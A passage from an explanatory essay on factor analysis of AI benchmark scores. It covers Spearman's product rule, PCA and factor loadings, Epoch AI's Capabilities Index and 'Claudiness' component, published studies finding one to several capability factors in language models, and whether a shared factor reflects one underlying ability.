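If translation and summarising correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42 and nothing else changes, the first product rises to 0.432 while the others stay at 0.3024, so one factor can no longer explain the table. Translation and summarising share something that mathematics and coding don't, perhaps skill with language. The general factor still accounts for 0.42 of their correlation, and this narrower ability accounts for the other 0.18. With the general factor removed, the two scores still correlate at about 0.32.

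The narrower ability also distorts the loadings if the researcher overlooks it. A researcher with data on only mathematics, translation and summarising would calculate loadings of 0.75, 0.84 and 0.72, instead of the correct 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Translation would look like the best guide to general capability, when mathematics is. With only three tasks, the researcher could not detect this mistake from the data.

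In real data the products never agree exactly, so researchers have to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

### Principal components and factors

For larger tables, researchers use a computer and usually choose between principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis. The two methods measure different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. PCA finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, whether that variance is shared between tasks or specific to one. Factor analysis splits each task's variance into a part it shares with other tasks and a part specific to it, and uses only the shared part to estimate the factor.

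PCA produces weights, and their squares add up to 1. It also produces an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the component. If the scores are standardised, so that each task has a variance of 1, an eigenvalue of 3 means that the component captures as much variance as three whole tasks. Multiplying a weight by the square root of the eigenvalue turns it into a loading:

$$L_i = w_i\sqrt{\lambda}$$

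For the four tasks in the table above, the first component has an eigenvalue of 2.69, and its square root is 1.64.

| Task | Correct loading | PCA weight | PCA loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.89 |
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.520 | 0.85 |
| Translation | 0.70 | 0.486 | 0.80 |
| Summarising | 0.60 | 0.443 | 0.73 |

PCA ranks the tasks correctly but overstates the loadings of those that track the general factor weakly, because the component includes some of the variance specific to each task. The component accounts for 67 percent of the variance, compared with 57.5 percent for the general factor. Factor analysis would recover the correct loadings here because I built the table from one factor.

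 The difference between the methods shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

Weights from different studies aren't directly comparable because, unlike loadings, they tend to get smaller as tasks are added. If 100 tasks all track the component equally well, each has a weight of 0.1, while four such tasks would each have a weight of 0.5.

Researchers also need to decide how many components to keep, because a component can look large by chance. In a table of random numbers with 40 systems and 20 tasks, the first component typically captures about 13 percent of the variance, although an equal share would be 5 percent. Parallel analysis generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. If the real table had gaps, the random ones should have the same gaps, filled in the same way, because filling gaps creates correlations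 even in noise.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to language models' scores on benchmarks created in 2023 or later. It includes only models with at least eight scores. It converts the scores to logits and estimates each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight.

The first component captured about half the variance, and all the weights it reported were positive. These twelve benchmarks account for 80 percent of the total weight:

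| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 0.29 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | School competition mathematics | 0.28 |
| LiveBench | A regularly updated mix of tasks | 0.27 |
| SimpleBench | Questions that ordinary people found easier than models did | 0.27 |
| Balrog | Playing games | 0.27 |
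| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Advanced mathematics | 0.25 |
| CadEval | Computer-aided design | 0.24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.23 |
| GSO-Bench | Making software run faster | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | 0.19 |

GPQA Diamond's weight of 0.30 can correspond to a much higher loading. If the analysis had 20 standardised benchmarks, a component that explained half the variance would have an eigenvalue of 10. The loadings would then be about 0.95 for GPQA Diamond and 0.60 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The number 20 is only illustrative, so these loadings give only a rough idea of how strong the relationships are.

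FrontierMath Tier 4 may have a low weight because most models in the data probably scored close to zero on it, which would weaken its correlations with the other benchmarks. The low weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that very hard mathematics is a poor guide to general capability. Filling in missing scores from similar models may have made the first component look larger than it is. In the parallel analysis, the first component was far larger than those from random data, while the second was only borderline.

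In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, using only models that had taken both, so it didn't have to fill in missing scores. It calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So models' ranking in mathematics predicts their ranking on a coding test nearly as well as their ranking on another coding test does.

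Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in these correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, and those models were not chosen at random. The models' release dates also vary widely. One of the measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any task would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for tasks to rank them differently. The median of 0.73 therefore probably overstates the correlation among the best models of a single year.

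### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index handles missing scores by fitting a curve to the scores that exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ with

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for single questions, but here it applies to the average score on a whole benchmark.

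The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the first, model X scores 50 percent and model Y scores 73 percent, which puts Y one unit above X. On the second, Y scores 50 percent and model Z scores 73 percent, which puts Z one unit above Y and therefore two units above X.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered 19 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

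The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The current index instead sets the scale by fixing the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It also uses a Bayesian method, which produces its 90 percent intervals. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

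The relative sizes of gaps on the index also depend on the shape of the curve, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains. With an S-shaped curve at a slope of 1, the step from 27 to 50 percent is one unit and the step from 50 to 88 percent is two. With a straight line, the second step would be 1.65 times as large as the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data don't show which is right. The choice affects the order of the models much less.

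Lee reported a top score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed it by two points and GPT-5.6 Sol by four. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top. Published scores can shift slightly as Epoch AI adds new results, even for models whose own results have not changed. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

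A high index score doesn't guarantee good performance on every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models now at the top of the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, so it would produce one whether or not a common factor existed. Better evidence for a common factor comes from how well that number predicts individual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81 percent of the variance on average. However, the model was fitted to those same scores, so this is weaker evidence than equally accurate predictions of new scores would be.

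A benchmark's slope on the index also differs from its loading. The slope describes how quickly the average score rises with capability, while the loading also depends on how closely models follow the curve. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so in a group of models whose index scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, differences in capability spread WeirdML scores by about 10 percentage points near its midpoint. If other influences add a spread of 5 percentage points, the loading is 0.89. If they add 10, it is 0.71. A benchmark with a shallow slope can therefore be a good guide to general capability if its scores contain little noise.

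### When only one system has passed

All these methods need systems to differ on the task, which creates a problem for milestones. When a task is new, every system fails it, so it has no correlation with anything. Once one system passes, we can calculate a correlation, but it contains almost no information about the task.

Suppose 50 systems attempt a task and only the most capable one passes, with a general factor score 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The correlation between passing and the general factor is then $2.2/\sqrt{49}$, or 0.31. If the same system is also the only one to solve a crossword, the crossword's correlation with the general factor is also 0.31. The two tasks correlate perfectly with each other, whatever they require, because the calculation measures only which system passed.

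A low pass rate also makes a strong relationship look weaker. Suppose a system passes a task if its underlying skill is above some threshold, and that skill has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. If half the systems pass, the correlation between passing and the general factor is 0.64. It falls to 0.47 if 10 percent pass and to 0.28 if 2 percent pass. Statisticians can correct for this when a reasonable number of systems pass, but one success gives them almost no data for the correction.

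Benchmarks with very low scores cause similar trouble for the index. Suppose the best model is at 150 on the index and scores 2 percent on a new benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 0.21, like that of ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 169. If the slope is 0.08, like that of WeirdML, its difficulty is about 199. At 14 points a year, the best model would reach 50 percent in about 16 months in the first case and three and a half years in the second. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

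If every system would otherwise score zero, researchers can reveal differences by giving credit for each completed stage of the task, or by running each system many times and recording how often it passes. But partial credit can reward routine work that doesn't solve the hard part of a problem. A system might complete nine routine steps of a proof and be unable to do the tenth, which is the reason the problem was open. Repeated attempts avoid this but can be expensive, and a system that fails 100 times may still have a small chance of success.

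Another option is to use the loadings of similar, easier tasks. Someone interpreting the first solution to an open mathematical problem could look at loadings for competition problems and for FrontierMath. These are available immediately, but the observer has to decide which tasks are similar, and a loading can change with difficulty. For instance, easier problems may mostly require standard techniques, while the open one needed a new idea. A range of loadings is therefore safer than a single figure. A set of related problems of varying difficulty would cover more systems, although *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that spreading a fixed number of questions over a wider range of difficulty leaves fewer at each level and makes the results noisier.

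Observers can also wait until more systems pass, which gives the most direct estimate of the loading and may take only months at the current rate of progress. By then, though, developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, so the loading may differ from what it was when the first system passed. Waiting may not work at all for an open mathematical problem, because once someone publishes the proof, later models can learn it from their training data or look it up, which makes solving the problem a different task.

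## What published analyses of language models have found

Researchers have fitted factors to language models' scores since 2023 and have found anywhere from one factor to seven. The two earliest studies cover models that developers have since replaced, so their exact loadings are out of date, but they still show how much a loading depends on which models and tasks the researchers chose.

### Three factors among early models

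*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. The scores came from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and covered 27 tasks, from summarising news articles to solving arithmetic problems. Correlations between task scores were mostly positive and averaged 0.56.

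To choose the number of factors, they used a procedure called the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how simple it is. It selected three factors, which together explained 82 percent of the variance:

- Comprehension, with a loading of 0.91 for summarising BBC articles.
- Reasoning, with a loading of 0.96 for arithmetic word problems.
- Language modelling, or predicting the next piece of a text, with a loading of 0.88 for a large text collection called the Pile.

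The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where 0.95 or more usually counts as good. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, also produced three factors with similar loadings.

However, the reasoning factor depends almost entirely on two models. Two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for about 78 percent of the variance in the scores, so the high loadings mostly reflect how far ahead they were. This is nearly the same problem as estimating a loading when only one system has passed a task.

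The language-modelling factor is explained by instruction tuning, the extra training in following instructions that developers often give a model. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting raw text (−0.50), because the tuning moves them away from that goal.

Burnell and colleagues did not fit a general factor above their three factors, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. Spearman's product rule gives loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, so a general factor among these models would have been almost identical to comprehension. The calculation depends on the 0.22 correlation, though, and with only 29 models the true correlation could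 easily be zero.

### From 85 percent to 66

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in a large sample of models, though the analysis changed a great deal between the first and final versions. The first version covered 1,232 models and reported a single factor that explained 85 percent of the variance. The final version, which appeared in 2024, covers 591 models and 12 tests, and its general factor explains about 66 percent.

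The models came from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and test results. Many entries there are slight variations on the same model. The final version removed 85 percent of the initial 3,862 entries, partly by discarding models of the same size with very similar names.

Ilić and Gignac chose the 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. The correlations between test scores were all positive, averaging 0.73. But a statistical model with a general ability above these four gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with only one factor fitted the data poorly.

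One published analysis used a bifactor model, in which a test can depend on a general factor and also on a narrower factor unrelated to it. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with the highest for a test of algebra, statistics and econometrics. Loadings on the narrower factor, which combined reading with subject knowledge, averaged 0.50. The model also had to allow for correlations within three pairs of tests that the factors didn't explain. The researchers chose this structure after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

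Removing near-copies probably doesn't explain most of the drop from 85 to 66 percent, because larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. The choice of tests and the second factor are more likely explanations.

The correlations also show that a test's subject can be a poor guide to its loading. Ethics and health knowledge correlated at 0.98, while two tests built from the same set of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the table. Each mathematics test had about 50 questions or fewer, so noise lowered their correlation, but correcting for it raises the figure only to about 0.44.

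### Intelligence or achievement

The title of the final version ends with the question of whether the factor indicates general intelligence or "achievement". Achievement here means what a system has already learned to do, and intelligence means the ability to solve problems that are new to it. In a separate paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that language models may show more achievement than intelligence, because developers train them on so much material that few test questions are really new to them.

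Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. They also note that their tests contain no spatial problems, which they would expect a measure of general intelligence to include.

After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test, in which experts on human intelligence would write a completely new set of IQ tests for the machine. In the easier version, its makers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. In the harder version, the machine would have only the data and algorithms it already had. This distinction is close to Chollet's view that skill is weak evidence of intelligence if developers can prepare for the task.

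The distinction matters less for predicting how a system will do on familiar tasks than on new ones. Achievement is a reliable guide for a bank that wants a model to check standard contracts, but not for someone who hopes the same model will solve an unfamiliar scientific problem.

### One factor among newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance.

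| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.93 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.92 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long documents | 0.88 |
| AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | Completing tasks on a command line | 0.83 |
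| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions from many academic fields | 0.83 |
| τ-Bench | Helping simulated customers | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.77 |

These are correlations with a fitted factor, so the equations for updating an estimate apply directly. If a model from this population scores two standard deviations above average on GPQA Diamond, its expected general factor is about 1.9 standard deviations above average, with a 90 percent range from 1.3 to 2.4. If it scores two standard deviations above average on Humanity's Last Exam instead, the expected value is 1.5, with a 90 percent range from 0.5 to 2.6.

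Humanity's Last Exam looks like the hardest benchmark on the list and has the lowest loading. One possible reason is that many of the weaker models scored close to zero, which may also have happened with FrontierMath Tier 4. Another is that some of its questions depend on obscure facts that even a very capable model may not have been trained on.

### Basic tasks outside the ten benchmarks

The same paper introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark based on three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In a spatial memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

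Haznitrama and colleagues gave the NeuroCognition tests to ten models and found that the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably strong, but its exact strength is unclear. The factor analysis did not include these tests, so they have no loadings on its general factor.

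Scores on Raven's matrices presented as pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL solved 49 percent of these puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28 percent, although GPT-5 was stronger on most standard benchmarks. People solved about 81 percent. An observer could therefore have inferred very little about a model's ability to write code from its success on the picture puzzles.

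People and models also found different parts of the spatial memory test hard. People's mistakes came mostly from forgetting which boxes they had opened, and they scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see their previous moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on that version and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, so its main difficulty seems to have been using information from the picture.

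All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The low correlation for picture puzzles is also uncertain, because with only ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. Still, this result is a good reason not to assume that an untested kind of task has a loading above 0.75 just because ten other kinds do.

### From total scores to individual questions

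A total score does not show which questions a model got right. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the answers to individual questions from 4,287 entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks had 20,743 questions in total, too many to analyse at once, so they drew hundreds of small random samples of questions and fitted six rival structures to them.

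| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of unseen answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | One ability explains everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
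| Bifactor | Each question depends on a general ability and one for its benchmark, all unrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The misfit column shows how far each structure is from reproducing the correlations between questions. In the last column, 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations best, but it predicts unseen answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model because it is flexible enough to fit noise in the data. A model with independent factors predicts answers well but can't explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues chose the ordinary bifactor model because it does well at both reproducing correlations and predicting answers, and is easier to interpret.

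In this model, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_g g + a_s s - b)}}$$

where $g$ is its general ability, $s$ is the ability specific to that benchmark, $b$ is the difficulty, and $a_g$ and $a_s$ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. Take a question with $a_g = 1$, $a_s = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. A system with $g = 1$ and $s = 0$ has a 50 percent chance of answering it, and so does a system with $g = 0$ and $s = 2$. One correct answer can't distinguish a generally capable system from one that is average overall but very good at this benchmark.

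Developers can raise a specific ability separately from the general factor. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, had much higher specific ability on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but a slightly lower general factor. The leaderboard data can't show that instruction tuning caused this, but it does suggest that a large gain on IFEval is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

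The evidence for a general factor is stronger than that for the benchmark factors. On the index for which Burnell and colleagues reported 0.70, independent factors scored 0.34, a single general factor scored 0.76 and the bifactor model scored 0.84. But when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the bifactor model still scored about 0.80, so nearly half of its advantage over a single factor came from its flexibility rather than from the actual benchmark groupings.

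Under every structure, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the fitted abilities could explain. This can happen, for example, when certain models misread an answer format and fail many unrelated questions that use it. Fixing the formatting problem could then raise a model's score by several points without making it any better at the subjects.

### Who made the model, and who comes first

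Hardy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores came from different sources. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43 percent. The contributor, mainly the account that submitted the model, accounted for about 9 percent, the model's basic architecture for 4 percent, and the type of tuning and deployment for 2 percent. Contributors accounted for about 15 percent of the variation that did not come from benchmark difficulty.

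Some of this variation is systematic. Some contributors have better data or training methods, which can make their models better at many things. Others may be better at preparing models for this leaderboard. Knowing the contributor doesn't show which explanation is right, so an observer needs results from tests the contributor did not prepare for.

Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard score produced a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two lists. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1 percent stayed in that group.

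That is far more change than a correlation of 0.86 would normally produce. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about half of those models would have kept their place. Something must have affected the top of the leaderboard in particular. Some models there may have been good at the specific benchmarks, or tuned for them. The adjustment may also have contributed, because the general factor estimates accounted for a model's size, type and contributor.

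This matters for milestones because the system that achieves one is usually at the top of some ranking. A high rank is good evidence that a system is better than most, but much weaker evidence that it has more general ability than its closest rivals.

### Why the number of factors differs

The studies appear to disagree, but much of the disagreement comes from their designs.

| Study | Systems | Tasks | Result |
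|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 tests | One general factor and one narrower factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 entries | 6 benchmarks, analysed by question | One general factor and six narrower factors |

An analysis can find a factor only if several of its measurements depend on that factor. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they included four tasks that measured text prediction directly. The later studies had no such tasks.

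For the same reason, researchers who analyze total scores can miss abilities that they would find by analyzing individual questions. Suppose each question on a 100-question benchmark has a loading of 0.4 on a general factor and 0.3 on an ability specific to that benchmark. The general factor explains only 16 percent of the variance in one answer. Adding up the answers averages out most of the noise, so the general factor explains 62 percent of the variance in the total and the specific ability explains 35 percent. With only one total per benchmark, researchers can't distinguish the specific ability from noise. Finding one factor in ten benchmark totals is therefore compatible with finding seven in thousands of individual questions.

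The range of systems affects the loadings more than it affects the number of factors. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 among all models would have a loading of about 0.72 in a group where the general factor varies half as much.

Near-copies make a sample seem more informative than it is. Suppose 4,000 entries consist of 100 original models with 40 variants each, and the scores of variants of the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The 4,000 entries would then estimate an average only about as precisely as 195 independent models. If one popular model happens to be good at both mathematics and law, that coincidence appears 40 times in the sample.

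The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly. They cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. Haznitrama and colleagues relied on this method, so their data could contain a weaker second factor. Bifactor models tend to make the general factor look too strong in human data, but nobody has established whether they do the same with language models.

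### Rating the questions instead

Researchers usually name a factor by looking at the tasks with the highest loadings on it. Even if the factor is stable, the name can be misleading when those tasks require several abilities. Burnell and colleagues classified TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a test of knowledge, but its loading on their reasoning factor was close to 1. They suggested that a model must reason to avoid a familiar wrong answer, but the correlations alone can't confirm that.

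*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties a test needs to measure a particular ability. It must be sensitive, with questions that range from easy to hard in that ability. It must also be specific, so that success doesn't depend heavily on other abilities. A history exam written in very difficult English isn't specific for many students, because a low score could reflect poor English or poor knowledge of history.

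In an alternative method called ADeLe, a language model first uses 18 written rubrics to rate each question's demands on abilities such as reasoning and on various kinds of knowledge. A question that needs no specialist knowledge gets a zero for knowledge, while one that needs advanced expertise gets a high rating. Researchers then test a system and find the level of each demand at which it succeeds about half the time. These levels form a profile of the system's abilities, which researchers can compare with the demands of a new task.

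The ratings stay the same when the population of models changes, which is a large advantage over loadings. They can also be useful when only one system has solved a task, because rating a task doesn't require scores to vary. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially on new tasks.

But someone still has to choose the scales, and a rubric can miss what makes a question hard. Unsolved problems are hard to rate because nobody knows what solving them requires until someone does it. The ratings also don't show which abilities tend to occur together, so scores from many systems are still needed to judge how much one success should raise expectations for other tasks.

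### What to assume about an ordinary benchmark

A loading of about 0.8 is a reasonable starting guess for a text benchmark with definite answers, given a mix of weak and strong models. Ilić and Gignac found an average loading of 0.81, and Haznitrama and colleagues found 0.86. The general factor explained 66 and 75 percent of the variance, respectively, compared with roughly 40 to 60 percent in people. Epoch AI's lower figure of about half came from different benchmarks and a table with many missing scores.

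A guess at a benchmark's loading on general ability should be lower when comparing only the best models. If general ability varies half as much among them as among all models, the loading of GPQA Diamond falls from 0.94 to about 0.82, and that of Humanity's Last Exam falls from 0.77 to about 0.51. The guess should also be lower for a benchmark that developers can easily train for or one that relies on pictures.

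For many other tasks, there is hardly any basis for guessing how much success reveals about general capability. None of these factor analyses included the tasks that people are most likely to call milestones, such as controlling a robot, writing a good novel, managing a project for several months or solving a problem that nobody had solved before. These tasks are expensive to set and hard to grade, so few models have attempted them under the same conditions.

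## Whether a common factor means a common ability

To predict how a model will do on a task that no factor analysis has covered, an observer needs to know why scores on other tasks rise together. One ability might help with many tasks, or developers might be improving many separate abilities at once, just as a school that hires better teachers in every department gets better results in both French and physics.

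### Why correlations can't settle it

Suppose systems differ in a single ability, and mathematics and coding each have a loading of 0.9 on it. Their scores then correlate at 0.81. Now suppose that mathematics and coding need completely different abilities, but developers with larger budgets buy more of both. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the budget, the two scores again correlate at 0.81. The same equation describes both cases:

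$$z_i = 0.9\,c + \sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}\,e_i$$

Here $c$ is the shared ability in one explanation and the budget in the other. Collecting more scores on the same tasks doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same scores.

The two explanations make different predictions about tasks that no developer has trained for, such as spotting forged stamps. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average in mathematics. Both explanations predict a coding score about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If spotting forgeries also has a loading of 0.9 on a shared ability, the same prediction applies to it. But if it needs a separate ability that no developer has paid to train, the best guess is an average score.

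The two explanations also predict different results when a developer trains a system more on mathematics alone. Its coding should improve too if the training raises a shared ability, but not if the abilities are separate.

### The same dispute about people

Charles Spearman thought a single cause produced the correlations between people's test scores, and he later compared it to a mental energy. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a single cause. He generated test scores by throwing dice, with no general factor, and got the pattern that Spearman had treated as evidence for one.

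Thomson's idea was that each test uses a sample of many small abilities, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and that each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses a share $p_i$ and another uses a share $p_j$, they have about $100\,p_i p_j$ abilities in common. The correlation between them is then

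$$r_{ij} = \frac{100\,p_i p_j}{\sqrt{100\,p_i \times 100\,p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

This is Spearman's product rule, with $\sqrt{p}$ as the loading. The four tasks in the earlier invented table had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Thomson's theory would produce the same table if mathematics used 81 of the small abilities, coding 64, translation 49 and summarising 36. A high loading would then mean that a task uses many small abilities, rather than that it depends heavily on one big ability.

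In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then teaches the child more words. Suppose two abilities have unrelated starting potentials, and each ends up $m$ points higher for every point of the other. Their final levels have a correlation of $2m/(1 + m^2)$, which is 0.55 when $m$ is 0.3.

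These theories predict different effects of training. If there is a single cause, raising it should improve scores on every test that depends on it. In Thomson's theory, practising one test should improve scores on another to the extent that both use the same small abilities. In mutualism, gains should spread gradually from one ability to the others it helps. A finished language model has fixed parameters, so mutualism could explain what happens while the model is learning, but not afterwards.

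People's brains also have much the same parts, built from the same kinds of nerve cell, so a difference in how well those cells work could affect almost everything a person does. AI systems may have no parts in common. The software in a self-driving car can't answer a written question about the highway code, while a language model that works only with text may know the code but can't see the road. A factor fitted to both would mostly reflect which inputs and outputs their makers gave them.

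Language models resemble each other much more closely than AI systems in general do. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network, and they learn from overlapping text. A common ability is therefore more plausible among them, but their developers also work on many of the same skills.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

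Past AI systems have differed in how far their abilities extended beyond a single task. AlphaGo could play Go but do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis, which captured about half the variance in benchmark scores, fits either world. Epoch AI therefore looked at the second component for a clue. These seven benchmarks account for over 80 percent of its total weight:

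| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
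| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness". Models score high on it if they are better at agentic tasks, which require a series of actions, than at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI and included GPT-5.

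Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because in a deep world the work on coding should have improved their mathematics too.

The second component was barely larger than those from random data, and its negative weights are partly a product of the method. Principal component analysis requires each new component's weights to be at right angles to those of the earlier ones. Since the first component's reported weights were all positive, the second almost had to have some of each sign. The table therefore doesn't show that getting better at agentic tasks makes a model worse at mathematics.

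Epoch AI may also have exaggerated the differences between companies by using similar models to fill in missing scores, because those models would often have come from the same developer.

Even a real second component would rule out only the most extreme deep world, because models could share one strong ability and still have specialities that depend on their developers' priorities. Those specialities seem to have lasted, since Epoch AI later found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

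Epoch AI thinks developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. But they might do this even if improvement carried over very well, for example because training directly on a customer's task would still be faster.

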